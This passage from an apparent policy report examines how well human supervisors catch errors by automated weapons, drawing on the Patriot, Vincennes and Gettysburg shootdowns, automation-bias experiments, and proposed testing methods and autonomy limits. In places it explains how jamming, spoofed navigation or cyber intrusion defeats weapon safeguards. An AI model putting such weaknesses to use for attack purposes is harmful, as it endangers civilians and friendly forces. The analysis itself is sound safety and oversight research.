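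Scharre's claim about the shots that did not happen is harder to check. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered changes to how the Patriot was operated, but those orders did not save White. In neither shootdown is an operator known to have stopped a battery that was about to fire on another friendly aircraft. There is some evidence that such shots were stopped on other occasions. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who visited a Patriot command post during the war, recalls in an account on the AI Incident Database that the officers were staring at their screens when a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Riggs says that operators were seeing missiles on their screens that were really friendly aircraft or nothing at all, and that the system only sometimes corrected itself. With that many false tracks, it is quite plausible that a fully autonomous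 Patriot would have shot down more than two aircraft.

The two readings are compatible because Bode and Watts ask whether a person made a real judgement about each target, while Scharre asks how much damage a failing weapon does before somebody stops it. A weapon crew that fails to make those judgements can still be worth having if it limits the damage. But stopping the weapon after its first wrongful engagement does not save those aboard the first aircraft, and it would be a poor safeguard if that aircraft were an airliner with hundreds of people on board.

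Bode and Watts also conclude more than the Tornado case can support. They regard the problem as partly inherent in supervising fast, complex machines, and say that training is necessary but not a complete solution. Yet this crew lacked a radio set, a list of codes and practice with false alarms, all of which an army can supply. The case shows that this crew was not in control, but a crew that had them might have been.

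### Two American cruisers

The US Navy's Aegis combat system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving to attack them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, which had not answered radio warnings in that time. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

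Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing, and the aircraft was transmitting a civilian IFF code. But the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. During the battle, at least one operator called out that the airliner was descending. The navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the error to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Aegis would have passed a test of tracking accuracy on this flight. To find the problem, testers would have had to watch a frightened crew use the display as an ambiguous aircraft approached.

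Thirty-six years later, in December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two US Navy fighter jets. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on the 22nd, the cruiser's team mistook an F/A-18 coming in to land on the carrier for a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired. The two airmen saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

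TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*, an early report, called the shootdown "all the more puzzling" because Gettysburg had much better sensors and data links than Vincennes. The navy's investigation, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, partly explains it. IFF had failed intermittently throughout the cruise, and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been dropping out for days. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was faulty. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they had reason to think that the two unidentified tracks were not friendly.

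Scharre claims that people can stop a failing weapon before it repeats its error. Gettysburg tests this claim better than the Patriot does, because the second shot came so soon after the first. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A human fail-safe who takes that long to react offers little protection against a weapon that can fire once a minute. The ship's team also tracked a third F/A-18 as a target but did not fire on it, so something or someone limited the harm to one aircraft hit and one near miss, though the published findings do not show what.

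In a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, the investigators wrote that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information available to him, although he had "low situational awareness" and his team could not help him regain it. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the navy blames too little training together and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

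Watchstanders across the group may have had enough information between them, but it didn't reach the captain in time. If so, this was not quite the meaningless control that Bode and Watts describe.

### A false alarm and a runaway gun

The best-known success of a human fail-safe involved a warning system. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he already doubted the new system. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the system's developers had evidently not dealt with before putting it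 into service.

Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the machine. He expected a nuclear war to start with a large attack, and the system reported only five missiles. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it had been small. He also did not decide whether to launch, and Scharre notes that nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done with a report of five missiles. Petrov removed one chance of catastrophe, but any estimate of its size is a guess.

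By contrast, nobody had time to make a judgement in an accident during a South African army exercise at Lohatla in October 2007. A computerised 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its intended arc and fired into neighbouring positions, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Early press reports suggested a possible software fault, but the defence ministry's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The accident often appears in lists of killings by autonomous weapons. If the ministry was right, it does not belong there, and more software testing would not have prevented it. A nearby crew can do little about a rapid-firing gun once it points the wrong way, so a physical stop that keeps the barrels inside a safe arc would protect them better than a supervisor would.

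### Faults that users find too late

Crews made mistakes in nearly all these incidents, but they did not write the Patriot's target criteria or design the Aegis display. In *Machine Failing*, which uses the Vincennes and the Patriot as cases, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the way militaries buy and develop software contributes to such accidents. Traditionally, officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the system to meet them, and the people who will operate it try it near the end. By then a confusing display or an unsuitable alarm threshold is expensive to change, so the military fields the system and trains its crews to work around the problem. Under Perrow's theory of normal accidents, some failures are unavoidable in complex systems, but Ding's argument implies that earlier and more frequent feedback from users could prevent many of them.

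The Gettysburg findings fit his argument fairly well. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board", so the fault was shared and not confined to cruisers. The navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that its contractors have shown they can fix software quickly. Sailors had been dealing with the IFF failures for weeks before the shootdown. If programmers had heard about the sailors' complaints as quickly as they heard about the accident, they might have fixed the software before the shootdown.

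The Patriot case fits Ding's argument less well. Users and testers had reported failures in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system for years, so the Pentagon had the feedback and did not act on it. A faster route from operators to programmers would not have helped unless someone with a budget also cared about those reports. Ding's remedy also has a drawback, because every quick correction makes earlier test results weaker evidence about the current software. That seems acceptable when fixing a known IFF fault, but less clearly so when changing the software that identifies targets.

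### The missing denominator

The catch rate, or the share of wrongful engagements that crews stop, can't be calculated from this history because the necessary numbers don't exist. In Iraq, Patriot crews failed to stop two wrongful engagements. If they stopped two others, their catch rate was 50%, and if they stopped 200, it was 99%. Riggs's story suggests that they did stop some, but no published count exists. Investigators write hundreds of pages about an aircraft that a crew shot down, but usually nothing about one that a crew decided to leave alone. Uneventful use goes unrecorded too. Bode and Watts report that at least 89 militaries have air-defence systems, but nobody has published how many hours those systems have run with friendly aircraft in range.

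The false-stop rate is slightly better documented. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, so they did not wrongly stop any of those engagements. But with only nine cases, the true rate could have been as high as 28%.

Much of what investigators learned is secret. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot report and classified the rest. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, which still do not explain the central error, and the navy blacked out many of the conclusions about Gettysburg. The public record is therefore probably weakest on technical causes, which testers would most want to read about.

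Most of these systems also followed written rules, which made their failures easier to investigate. The RAF's Board could trace the Tornado's misclassification to written criteria and say that those criteria should have been narrower. If a munition with a trained recogniser dived on a friendly tank, investigators would find no such criteria to correct.

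## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

Accident reports show that crews sometimes miss a machine's errors, but not how often. To find out, testers have to measure the supervisor's failure rates, as they would for any other component of the weapon.

### What the two rates do to the totals

Suppose an army's munitions propose 10,000 attacks, of which 100 (1%) are wrong and 9,900 are correct. A supervisor who catches 80% of the wrong attacks lets 20 through, and one who catches 20% lets 80 through. If either supervisor also stops 5% of the correct attacks, they block 495 of them.

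Even the better supervisor is usually wrong when they intervene. About 86% of the 575 attacks they stop are correct ones, because there are 99 correct proposals for every wrongful one. A commander who reviewed only the stops might tell this supervisor to intervene less, even though they prevented four-fifths of the wrongful attacks.

Someone who blocked every fifth attack without looking would catch about 20% of the mistaken ones, but would also block 1,980 correct ones. A supervisor is telling mistaken attacks from correct ones only if the catch rate is higher than the false-stop rate.

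The catch rate may also fall as the machine improves, because people tend to check a machine less carefully if it is nearly always right. If only 0.1% of 10,000 proposals are wrong, a supervisor who catches 80% of the errors lets 2 wrongful attacks through. If the catch rate drops to 20%, 8 get through. That is still fewer than 20, so the improved machine is worth having, but the army would be wrong to expect only 2.

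### People who checked an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's. Each person practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which part of the aircraft was obscured. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

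People changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it than knowing nothing. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures don't measure how often people caught errors.

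In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the survey group 18.2%. These figures adjust for differences such as age and practice score. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be between 4.4% and 12.1%.

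The cadets did not necessarily catch 92% of the AI's errors, because a cadet who ignored wrong advice may already have had the wrong answer. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The closest the experiment comes to a catch rate is a rough estimate, which assumes that both groups did as well on the easier test pictures as in practice. On that assumption, the cadets ended up with the right answer despite wrong advice about 69% of the time, and the public about 34%.

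Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would be a very high false-stop rate. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. Four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier pictures each would produce about 524 AI trials, whether or not the AI disagreed, and they count 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were already right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer, so the experiment probably cannot show how often people wrongly overrule a machine.

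Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it was reasonable given the description. But the advice was just as likely to be wrong whatever the cadets had heard about testing. Similarly, a weapon's good test record would encourage its supervisor to trust it even after it had left its operating envelope, when that trust was no longer warranted.

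In several ways the task was easier than supervising a weapon. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so nobody had to stay alert for hours. People gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's label first. The advice was wrong about half the time, while a fielded weapon might be wrong once in a hundred proposals. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. But people had only five practice pictures as training, and a professional crew might do much better.

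### Long watches and rote drills

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an American general, Michael Vane, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who went on to lead the army's work on the problem. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in when it fails.

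People miss a machine's errors partly because the errors are rare. If a weapon proposes an attack every half hour and 1% of its proposals are wrong, the supervisor will see an error about once in 50 hours, or roughly once in six eight-hour watches. Because all the other proposals are correct, the supervisor learns to see checking as a waste of effort. Someone who has only been monitoring a system also takes longer to notice a failure and work out what is happening than someone who has been operating it.

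More training could help, but Hawley thinks the army gave its crews too little and the wrong kind. It trained them in fixed drills so that they could join the duty roster quickly. He compares the crews to the brittle software, because both coped badly with anything unfamiliar. He would give crews hard cases that teach them when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. The army began to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training substantially, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. By 2017, crews testing new Patriot software were still having incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. A fully scripted test would therefore probably overstate how often crews catch the system's errors.

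Hawley draws on his experience and other people's research, but doesn't report how often people catch a machine's errors. His warnings are more credible because he wrote most of them down in 1992. One of the army's investigators later told him that he had predicted in his paper everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

Distrust can also be dangerous. Hawley points out that a crew that insists on checking everything could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a crew trusted the machine too much or too little. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, doubts that people can always serve as an effective fail-safe, and cites the Vincennes crew as having trusted Aegis too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the same crew as having rejected a correct output. The navy's finding that Aegis worked as designed fits the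 second reading better, although "rejected" may be too strong for a crew that misread a confusing display. Which reading is right affects how crews should be trained, because the first calls for more doubt of the machine and the second for more trust.

### Seeing only what the machine sees

A supervisor who looks at the same picture as the software tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 70 of the munition's 100 wrongful proposals come from misleading pictures, such as a distant friendly tank that looks just like an enemy one from the side, and the other 30 come from clear pictures that the software misread because of the background. A supervisor with only the camera picture might stop 27 of those 30, but only 7 of the 70 misleading ones. That is a catch rate of 34%, even with good eyesight and full attention.

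If the supervisor also has a map of the positions that friendly vehicles report by radio, and it exposes 56 of the 70 misleading cases, the catch rate rises to 83%. The supervisor could not reach that rate by studying the camera picture for longer. The map would not help with a farmer's tractor, which does not report its position, and it would fail if the enemy jammed the radios.

The second source has to contain information that the machine has not already used. The unanswered identification query in the Tornado case did not, because the machine had already used it. The software's score can also bias a supervisor, since someone who reads "tank, 0.94" before looking at the picture is likely to look for a tank. A display could ask for the supervisor's own answer first, as in the experiment with the cadets, though this would add a few seconds.

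A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would write a version of this into law. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The aim is sensible, but a source without AI is not always independent. An analyst who looks again at the photograph that misled the software adds little, and a second AI that detects radio signals might be a better check.

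### Seconds per decision and weapons per person

Independent information is useful only if the supervisor has time to consult it. In April 2026, ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would not cover defensive systems that must act without delay.

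ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on combat identification. How quickly drivers can judge whether the road ahead is clear seems a poor guide to how quickly people can judge whether a vehicle is hostile, which may require checking a map or calling another unit.

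The proposal also fits badly with ARI's own account of the Patriot, in which crews had ten seconds or less. ARI says that was too little time to understand and override the computer, so a five-second minimum would not have helped. The British inquiry into the Tornado put the time at about a minute, which suggests that the crew's lack of outside information mattered more than the shortage of time. Air-defence systems would probably be exempt anyway. ARI calls five seconds the bottom of the possible range, and says that operators would also need training, a good display and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Even so, designers could come to treat a legal minimum as the target. The rule would be most useful for weapons that would otherwise allow only one second without good reason.

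A minimum time per decision also does little if one person watches many weapons. Suppose each of several armed drones picks a target every five minutes on average, at random times, and attacks unless the supervisor stops it. A proper check takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of errors. If a second drone picks a target during that check, its attack goes ahead unexamined.

| Drones per supervisor | Share of attacks checked | Overall catch rate |
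|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 60% | 48% |
| 30 | 33% | 27% |

With ten drones, two attacks in five go unchecked because they coincide with another, even though the supervisor is checking something only 40% of the time. The table is optimistic because it leaves out any decline in the quality of the supervisor's checks under pressure and the time needed to switch between drones. If the drones waited for approval instead, every attack would be checked, but some would come too late.

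### Authority to refuse, and who takes the blame

A supervisor must also be free to overrule the machine. The army expected its Patriot crews to trust the system, so an operator who wrongly stopped a launch would have let a missile through against orders, while one who approved a bad launch would have followed procedure. The official requirement was "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley reports that in practice, having somebody at the controls was enough to meet it.

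Members of Congress heard a similar complaint on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough.

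If 1% of a machine's proposals are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything makes the same decision as a perfect supervisor 99% of the time. In a run of 100 proposals, there is about a 37% chance that none is wrong, in which case even the perfect supervisor would approve them all. An inspector therefore can't tell from the approval log whether the supervisor checked carefully or not at all.

If the weapon attacks the wrong target, the log records which operator pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can take the blame for it despite having had little power to prevent it, which protects the people who designed the system, bought it or wrote its procedures.

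Something close to this happened after a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White in 2003. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered launchers to "ready", because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crew had done what the army trained them to do and the evidence the board considered sufficient was much easier to see afterwards.

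Blaming the operator is unfair, and it can also make the weapon less safe. If an inquiry blames only the operator, nobody has to change the switch that turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. The threat of blame also affects the next supervisor, who will stop too many correct attacks if they expect punishment only for wrongful ones, and too few attacks if they expect it only for missed enemy missiles.

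Supervisors sometimes deserve blame for missing a machine's error, and measuring how often trained crews catch that error would help identify those cases. If nine out of ten crews stop it in a simulator, it is reasonable to ask why a crew in the field did not. If only two out of ten do, the fault lies mainly with whoever relied on a person to stop it.

### Testing the crew and the weapon together

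Supervision may still be useful despite these problems. Designers can change the display, the information supervisors receive, the length of their shifts and the number of weapons each person supervises, and testers can measure whether each change helps. The most direct test is to insert known errors into a simulated operation. Most of the machine's proposals are correct, but some are deliberately wrong, and the crew does not know which. Testers record how many wrong proposals the crew stops in time, how many it stops too late and how many correct ones it blocks.

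The experiment with the cadets is a simple version of this, but it gave wrong advice at random, so many of the wrong answers concerned aircraft that were easy to identify. A real recogniser tends to fail on unusual or misleading pictures. A weapons test should therefore insert errors that the weapon's own software has made, in simulation or during exercises. Otherwise testers will measure how well the crew catches mistakes that the machine seldom makes.

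Testers can estimate the catch rate more precisely when a test includes more errors. If crews stop 8 out of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 49% to 94%. If they stop 80 out of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. Testers should spread those 100 errors over many crews, because they can learn little about other crews from one crew's results.

Errors also have to be rare, or the crew won't get as bored as it would in service. If the machine makes one proposal a minute and 1% are wrong, it takes 167 hours of watches to produce 100 errors. Raising the error rate to 10% cuts this to 17 hours, but a crew that meets an error every ten minutes will stay more alert, and the measured catch rate will be too high. One compromise is to run most trials at the higher error rate and a few full-length watches at the realistic one, to see how much the catch rate falls.

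Testing crews with inserted errors could greatly reduce the number of live flights needed. Suppose 299 flights without a failure have ruled out an error rate above 1% for the munition alone, and crews have stopped 80 of 100 inserted errors. At the low end of the estimated range for the crews' success rate, at most 29% of errors get past them, so the munition and crew together should make a wrongful attack in no more than about 0.29% of engagements. Supporting that figure with live flights alone would take more than 1,000 clean trials. Confidence in the combined figure is slightly less than 95% because either estimate could be wrong, and the figure depends on the inserted errors resembling real ones.

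Testers should also measure what happens after a crew misses an error. They can repeat the same kind of error and count the wrongful attacks before somebody shuts the weapon down. When munitions share a fault, this count may matter more than the catch rate. A crew that misses the first error but halts every munition within 30 seconds could prevent more harm than one that catches most errors one at a time and never suspects a pattern.

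The results would apply only to crews with the same training, display and workload and, like flight results, only to the version of the software tested. An update could remove the errors that people spot easily and leave the ones they tend to miss. The weapon would then make fewer errors, but its crew would catch a smaller share of them. Testers would therefore have to repeat the crew trials, using errors made by the new version.

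## What limits the damage when no human can step in?

A supervisor can stop a wrongful engagement only if they have enough time to judge the target and a working connection to the weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to decide, and jamming may cut off a drone pilot who has minutes. In both cases, the harm a faulty weapon can do depends largely on limits people set beforehand.

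### Attacks that arrive in seconds

The US Navy's Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is a radar-guided 20 mm gun for destroying missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. It runs the whole engagement automatically. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists threat evaluation, firing and ceasing fire among its functions. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that the navy needed responses faster than human reactions.

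Suppose the gun can start hitting a missile at three kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres per second, covers that distance in ten seconds. One flying three times as fast takes just over three seconds. ARI proposed a five-second minimum for human decisions. That is half the time available against the slower missile and more than the time available against the faster one, which helps explain why ARI exempted such defences.

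People therefore make their main decision earlier, when they choose how much the system may do alone. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) describes four settings on the Aegis system. In the first, people and the computer judge together when and at what to shoot. In the second, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In the third, operators receive the data but the system works without them. In the fourth, called "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. People can override any of these settings, but whoever chooses one does not know what will later appear on the radar.

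The gun's magazine also limits the damage. It holds 1,550 rounds, and the gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024). That is about 21 seconds of fire at the top rate, which Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes as enough for several engagements before a reload. A crew with no time to judge each target can still stop a long series of engagements by switching the gun off after the first one or declining to reload.

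A guided missile may leave slightly more room for a human to intervene. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the Sea Sparrow's fire-control system as "manned only to intervene in automatic process" and gives the missile's flight time as 6 to 25 seconds. The missile homes on the reflection of the ship's radar beam, so an operator who saw a mistake could in principle cut the beam and make it miss.

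*Last line of defense*, an account by the Phalanx's manufacturer, Raytheon, describes the gun's first engagement at sea, when it stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit USS Gravely, with more than 300 sailors aboard. The engagement shows why a navy would accept an automatic gun, but one success is almost no evidence of how often the gun would fire at a friendly aircraft.

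Some campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons make an exception for systems like the Phalanx. Bode and Watts report that they do so because these systems attack munitions rather than people, operate in relatively controlled surroundings, and can be overridden by humans. Bode and Watts object that the exception treats a very small human role as acceptable merely because it is already common. The campaigners' reasons are good ones for a missile flying at a warship, but they don't cover everything the Phalanx can attack. General Dynamics also lists helicopters, small aircraft and fast boats as targets, and these are easier to confuse with civilian traffic. They are also usually slower than missiles, which gives a person time to look. The current version has an infrared camera and control stations so that operators can identify such targets before the gun fires.

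### Who does what in C-RAM

C-RAM puts the same gun on land to protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds. DVIDS's *Land Phalanx Weapon System Crew Optimizes Defense Capabilities* (2025) shows an American crew firing one in July 2025, during an exercise in US Central Command's area. The machine aims the gun and checks for friendly aircraft. According to Northrop Grumman's *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control*, it has to account for where each aircraft could fly during the engagement, as well as where it is when the order is given.

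A gun crew and an engagement operations cell split the human work. A trainer quoted in Army Technology's *C-RAM system* said getting the two to communicate was one of the hardest parts of certifying a unit. According to Scharre, someone still has to check the target and the sky before pressing the button to fire.

A person has time to approve firing at a single mortar round, which would stay in the air for about 29 seconds if fired at 45 degrees from four kilometres away, ignoring air resistance. But rocket launchers may fire 20 to 40 rockets at once, according to *FM 3-01.44* (2022), the U.S. Army's manual for short-range air defence. Spending five seconds on each of 20 rockets would take 100 seconds, so in practice a person could approve firing at the volley but not at each rocket. The gun's magazine would allow about one second of fire per rocket. The trainer claimed a kill probability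 above 80% against a mortar round, without giving test results. If the probability were exactly 80% against rockets, four of the 20 would still get through on average.

Sources disagree about whether anyone has to press a button before C-RAM fires. Singer wrote in 2009 that it fires "without human command". Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, lists it with the Phalanx among autonomous defensive systems. Hall, who worked on autonomy for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, adds that the record of such systems shows a need for safeguards against hitting friendly forces and civilians. Scharre's account is the most specific, but practice may have differed between units or years. Bode and Watts suggest that under time pressure, an approval can turn into a brief chance to veto. The distinction still matters if the operator freezes, because a gun that needs approval won't fire and the rocket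 will land, whereas a gun that fires unless vetoed will still shoot.

### Drones that lose their link

A drone pilot needs a radio link to see the target and call off the attack, so an enemy can remove that control by jamming the link. Ukrainian firms sell software that can complete the last part of an attack without the pilot, so that drones stay useful under Russian jamming. Wood and colleagues distinguish these drones from weapons such as the LRASM, which people launch expecting them to make the final choice of target themselves.

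How much the software decides depends on what the pilot did before the link failed. If the pilot marked a vehicle and the software only follows it, the pilot chose the target, as with a fire-and-forget missile. If the software can search for a target, or pick another after losing the first, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Makers' descriptions can be unclear about which kind of software a drone has. For example, TAF Drones says its module "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost", including against moving targets, which could describe either.

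It is also the maker's own claim, and Wood and colleagues cite no trial results for the module or for a similar product from another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law. They regard reliability and targeting mistakes as the main concerns with such systems. The test by Alblas and colleagues on videos from Ukraine is probably the closest measurement, but their image model had no extra training, and it was naming vehicles rather than following one that a pilot had marked. Their results can't be converted into a rate of wrongful engagements for any drone in service.

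Even a measured hit rate wouldn't show what happens when a drone misses. Suppose 100 drones lose their links after the pilot has marked a target, and 80 hit it. The other 20 may have hit empty ground or other vehicles. A buyer can compare products by their hit rates, but judging safety requires knowing what happened to those 20. That is hard to learn in war. A jammed drone can't send back its last seconds of video, so another drone would have to watch it.

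How long a drone flies without human control also depends on how far it is from the target when the link fails. At 25 metres per second, that is 20 seconds from 500 metres away and 200 seconds from five kilometres. In 200 seconds, the marked vehicle could drive behind a barn and a different one could come out.

### Limits that need no operator

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) divides the ways people can control an autonomous weapon into three groups. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross produced the report.

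- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect, and what it does when something goes wrong.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and others at risk out of the area.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

Speed and jamming weaken or remove human supervision, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the other controls must then be stricter. At a 2019 workshop, they tried out their ideas on fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of controls that would suit every case. Their classification rests on expert judgement and existing practice, so it doesn't show how well each control works.

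**Area.** If the munition is allowed to search only five of the ten kilometres of road, it will meet about half as many friendly vehicles, assuming they are evenly spread. A software monitor can enforce the boundary, but false navigation signals can defeat it by making the munition calculate that it is inside the area when it is not. Planners can add a list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, but only those they know about.

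**Duration.** A time limit reduces the chance that the situation changes after launch. Suppose friendly vehicles turn onto the road at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 1.5% during the HARM's flight of four and a half minutes, and 39% during the Harpy's two and a half hours. But a time limit of hours offers little protection from a fault that does all its damage in the first few minutes.

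**Target type.** Restricting the munition to tanks should protect cars and people on foot only if its recogniser can tell them from tanks. A tractor that the recogniser scores at 0.94 as a tank gets no protection. A restriction works better if it uses something simple that another sensor measures, such as speed. A gun that fires only at objects approaching at more than 200 metres per second won't attack a fishing boat, however a camera's software classifies it. Such criteria have to be narrow. The Patriot's were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them. An enemy may also be able to fake the measurement. The U.S. Army warns that advanced jamming can make a radar show a false speed, altitude and location.

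Boulanin and colleagues point out another weakness. Under the laws of war, whether people are protected can depend on what they are doing, and this can change faster than their appearance. For example, a tank's crew may be surrendering even though the vehicle still looks like a tank.

**Self-deactivation.** A weapon can stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it leaves its area, runs out of time or malfunctions. If the mechanism works, this prevents harm from stray weapons and from live warheads left on the ground. But if 2,000 munitions find no target and 99% of them destroy themselves, 20 remain dangerous. The mechanism can also respond only to faults that the weapon can detect, so it would not be triggered when a munition mistakes a tractor for a target with high confidence. Hall adds that an enemy might take over an autonomous weapon through a cyber attack. The intruder could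 presumably also switch off any limit that exists only in software.

When the link to its human supervisor fails, a munition can abandon the attack or continue it, and an enemy can exploit either rule. If it always abandons the attack, a jammer protects every target within its range. If it always continues, the enemy can remove the supervisor at will by jamming the link. The enemy might do that when the munition is near its own side's troops, or after finding a decoy that fools the software but not the supervisor.

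Wood and colleagues call the ability to continue a "fail-safe" because it saves the mission. As this report uses the term, that ability is closer to the opposite, because it lets the weapon carry on when nobody can stop it. A compromise would let the munition continue for only about 20 seconds, and only against a target the pilot had already marked. It would have to abandon the attack if it lost sight of that target, even briefly. The drawback is that the jammer would then protect more distant targets.

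A remote off switch cannot replace such a rule. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that a software kill switch needs a working link and a weapon that still responds to commands. The Patriot's crews had an advantage because they were beside the machine and could disable it by hand.

**Keeping people away** limits the damage because a misidentification cannot kill a civilian if none are in the area. Armies already use fences and warning signs around anti-vehicle mines, and navies can declare and enforce exclusion zones at sea. These measures fail if people don't hear the warning, can't leave, or return for their animals. An enemy can also move in among civilians. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such controls can be sufficient in towns, and they stress that a commander who declares a zone must still distinguish civilians from fighters. The same measures can keep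 friendly troops out, unless the weapon is meant to support them at close range.

### How much the limits reduce the damage

Suppose a weapon carries 20 missiles and fires four a minute, and a fault makes every shot a wrongful engagement, with the first coming 15 seconds after the fault appears. If a supervisor stops the weapon after two minutes, it makes at most 8 wrongful engagements. If nobody can stop it, it makes 20 and runs out of missiles after five minutes. Ten copies with the same fault would make 200 if nobody could stop them.

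These are worst cases, because they assume there are enough wrong objects to shoot at. More generally, if a weapon fires r times a minute for t minutes, carries M missiles, has K wrong objects within reach and fires at each object only once, it can make at most as many wrongful engagements as the smallest of rt, M and K. A time limit lowers t, a smaller magazine lowers M, and a smaller or emptier area lowers K.

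| What stops the weapon | Most wrongful engagements, one weapon | Ten copies with a shared fault |
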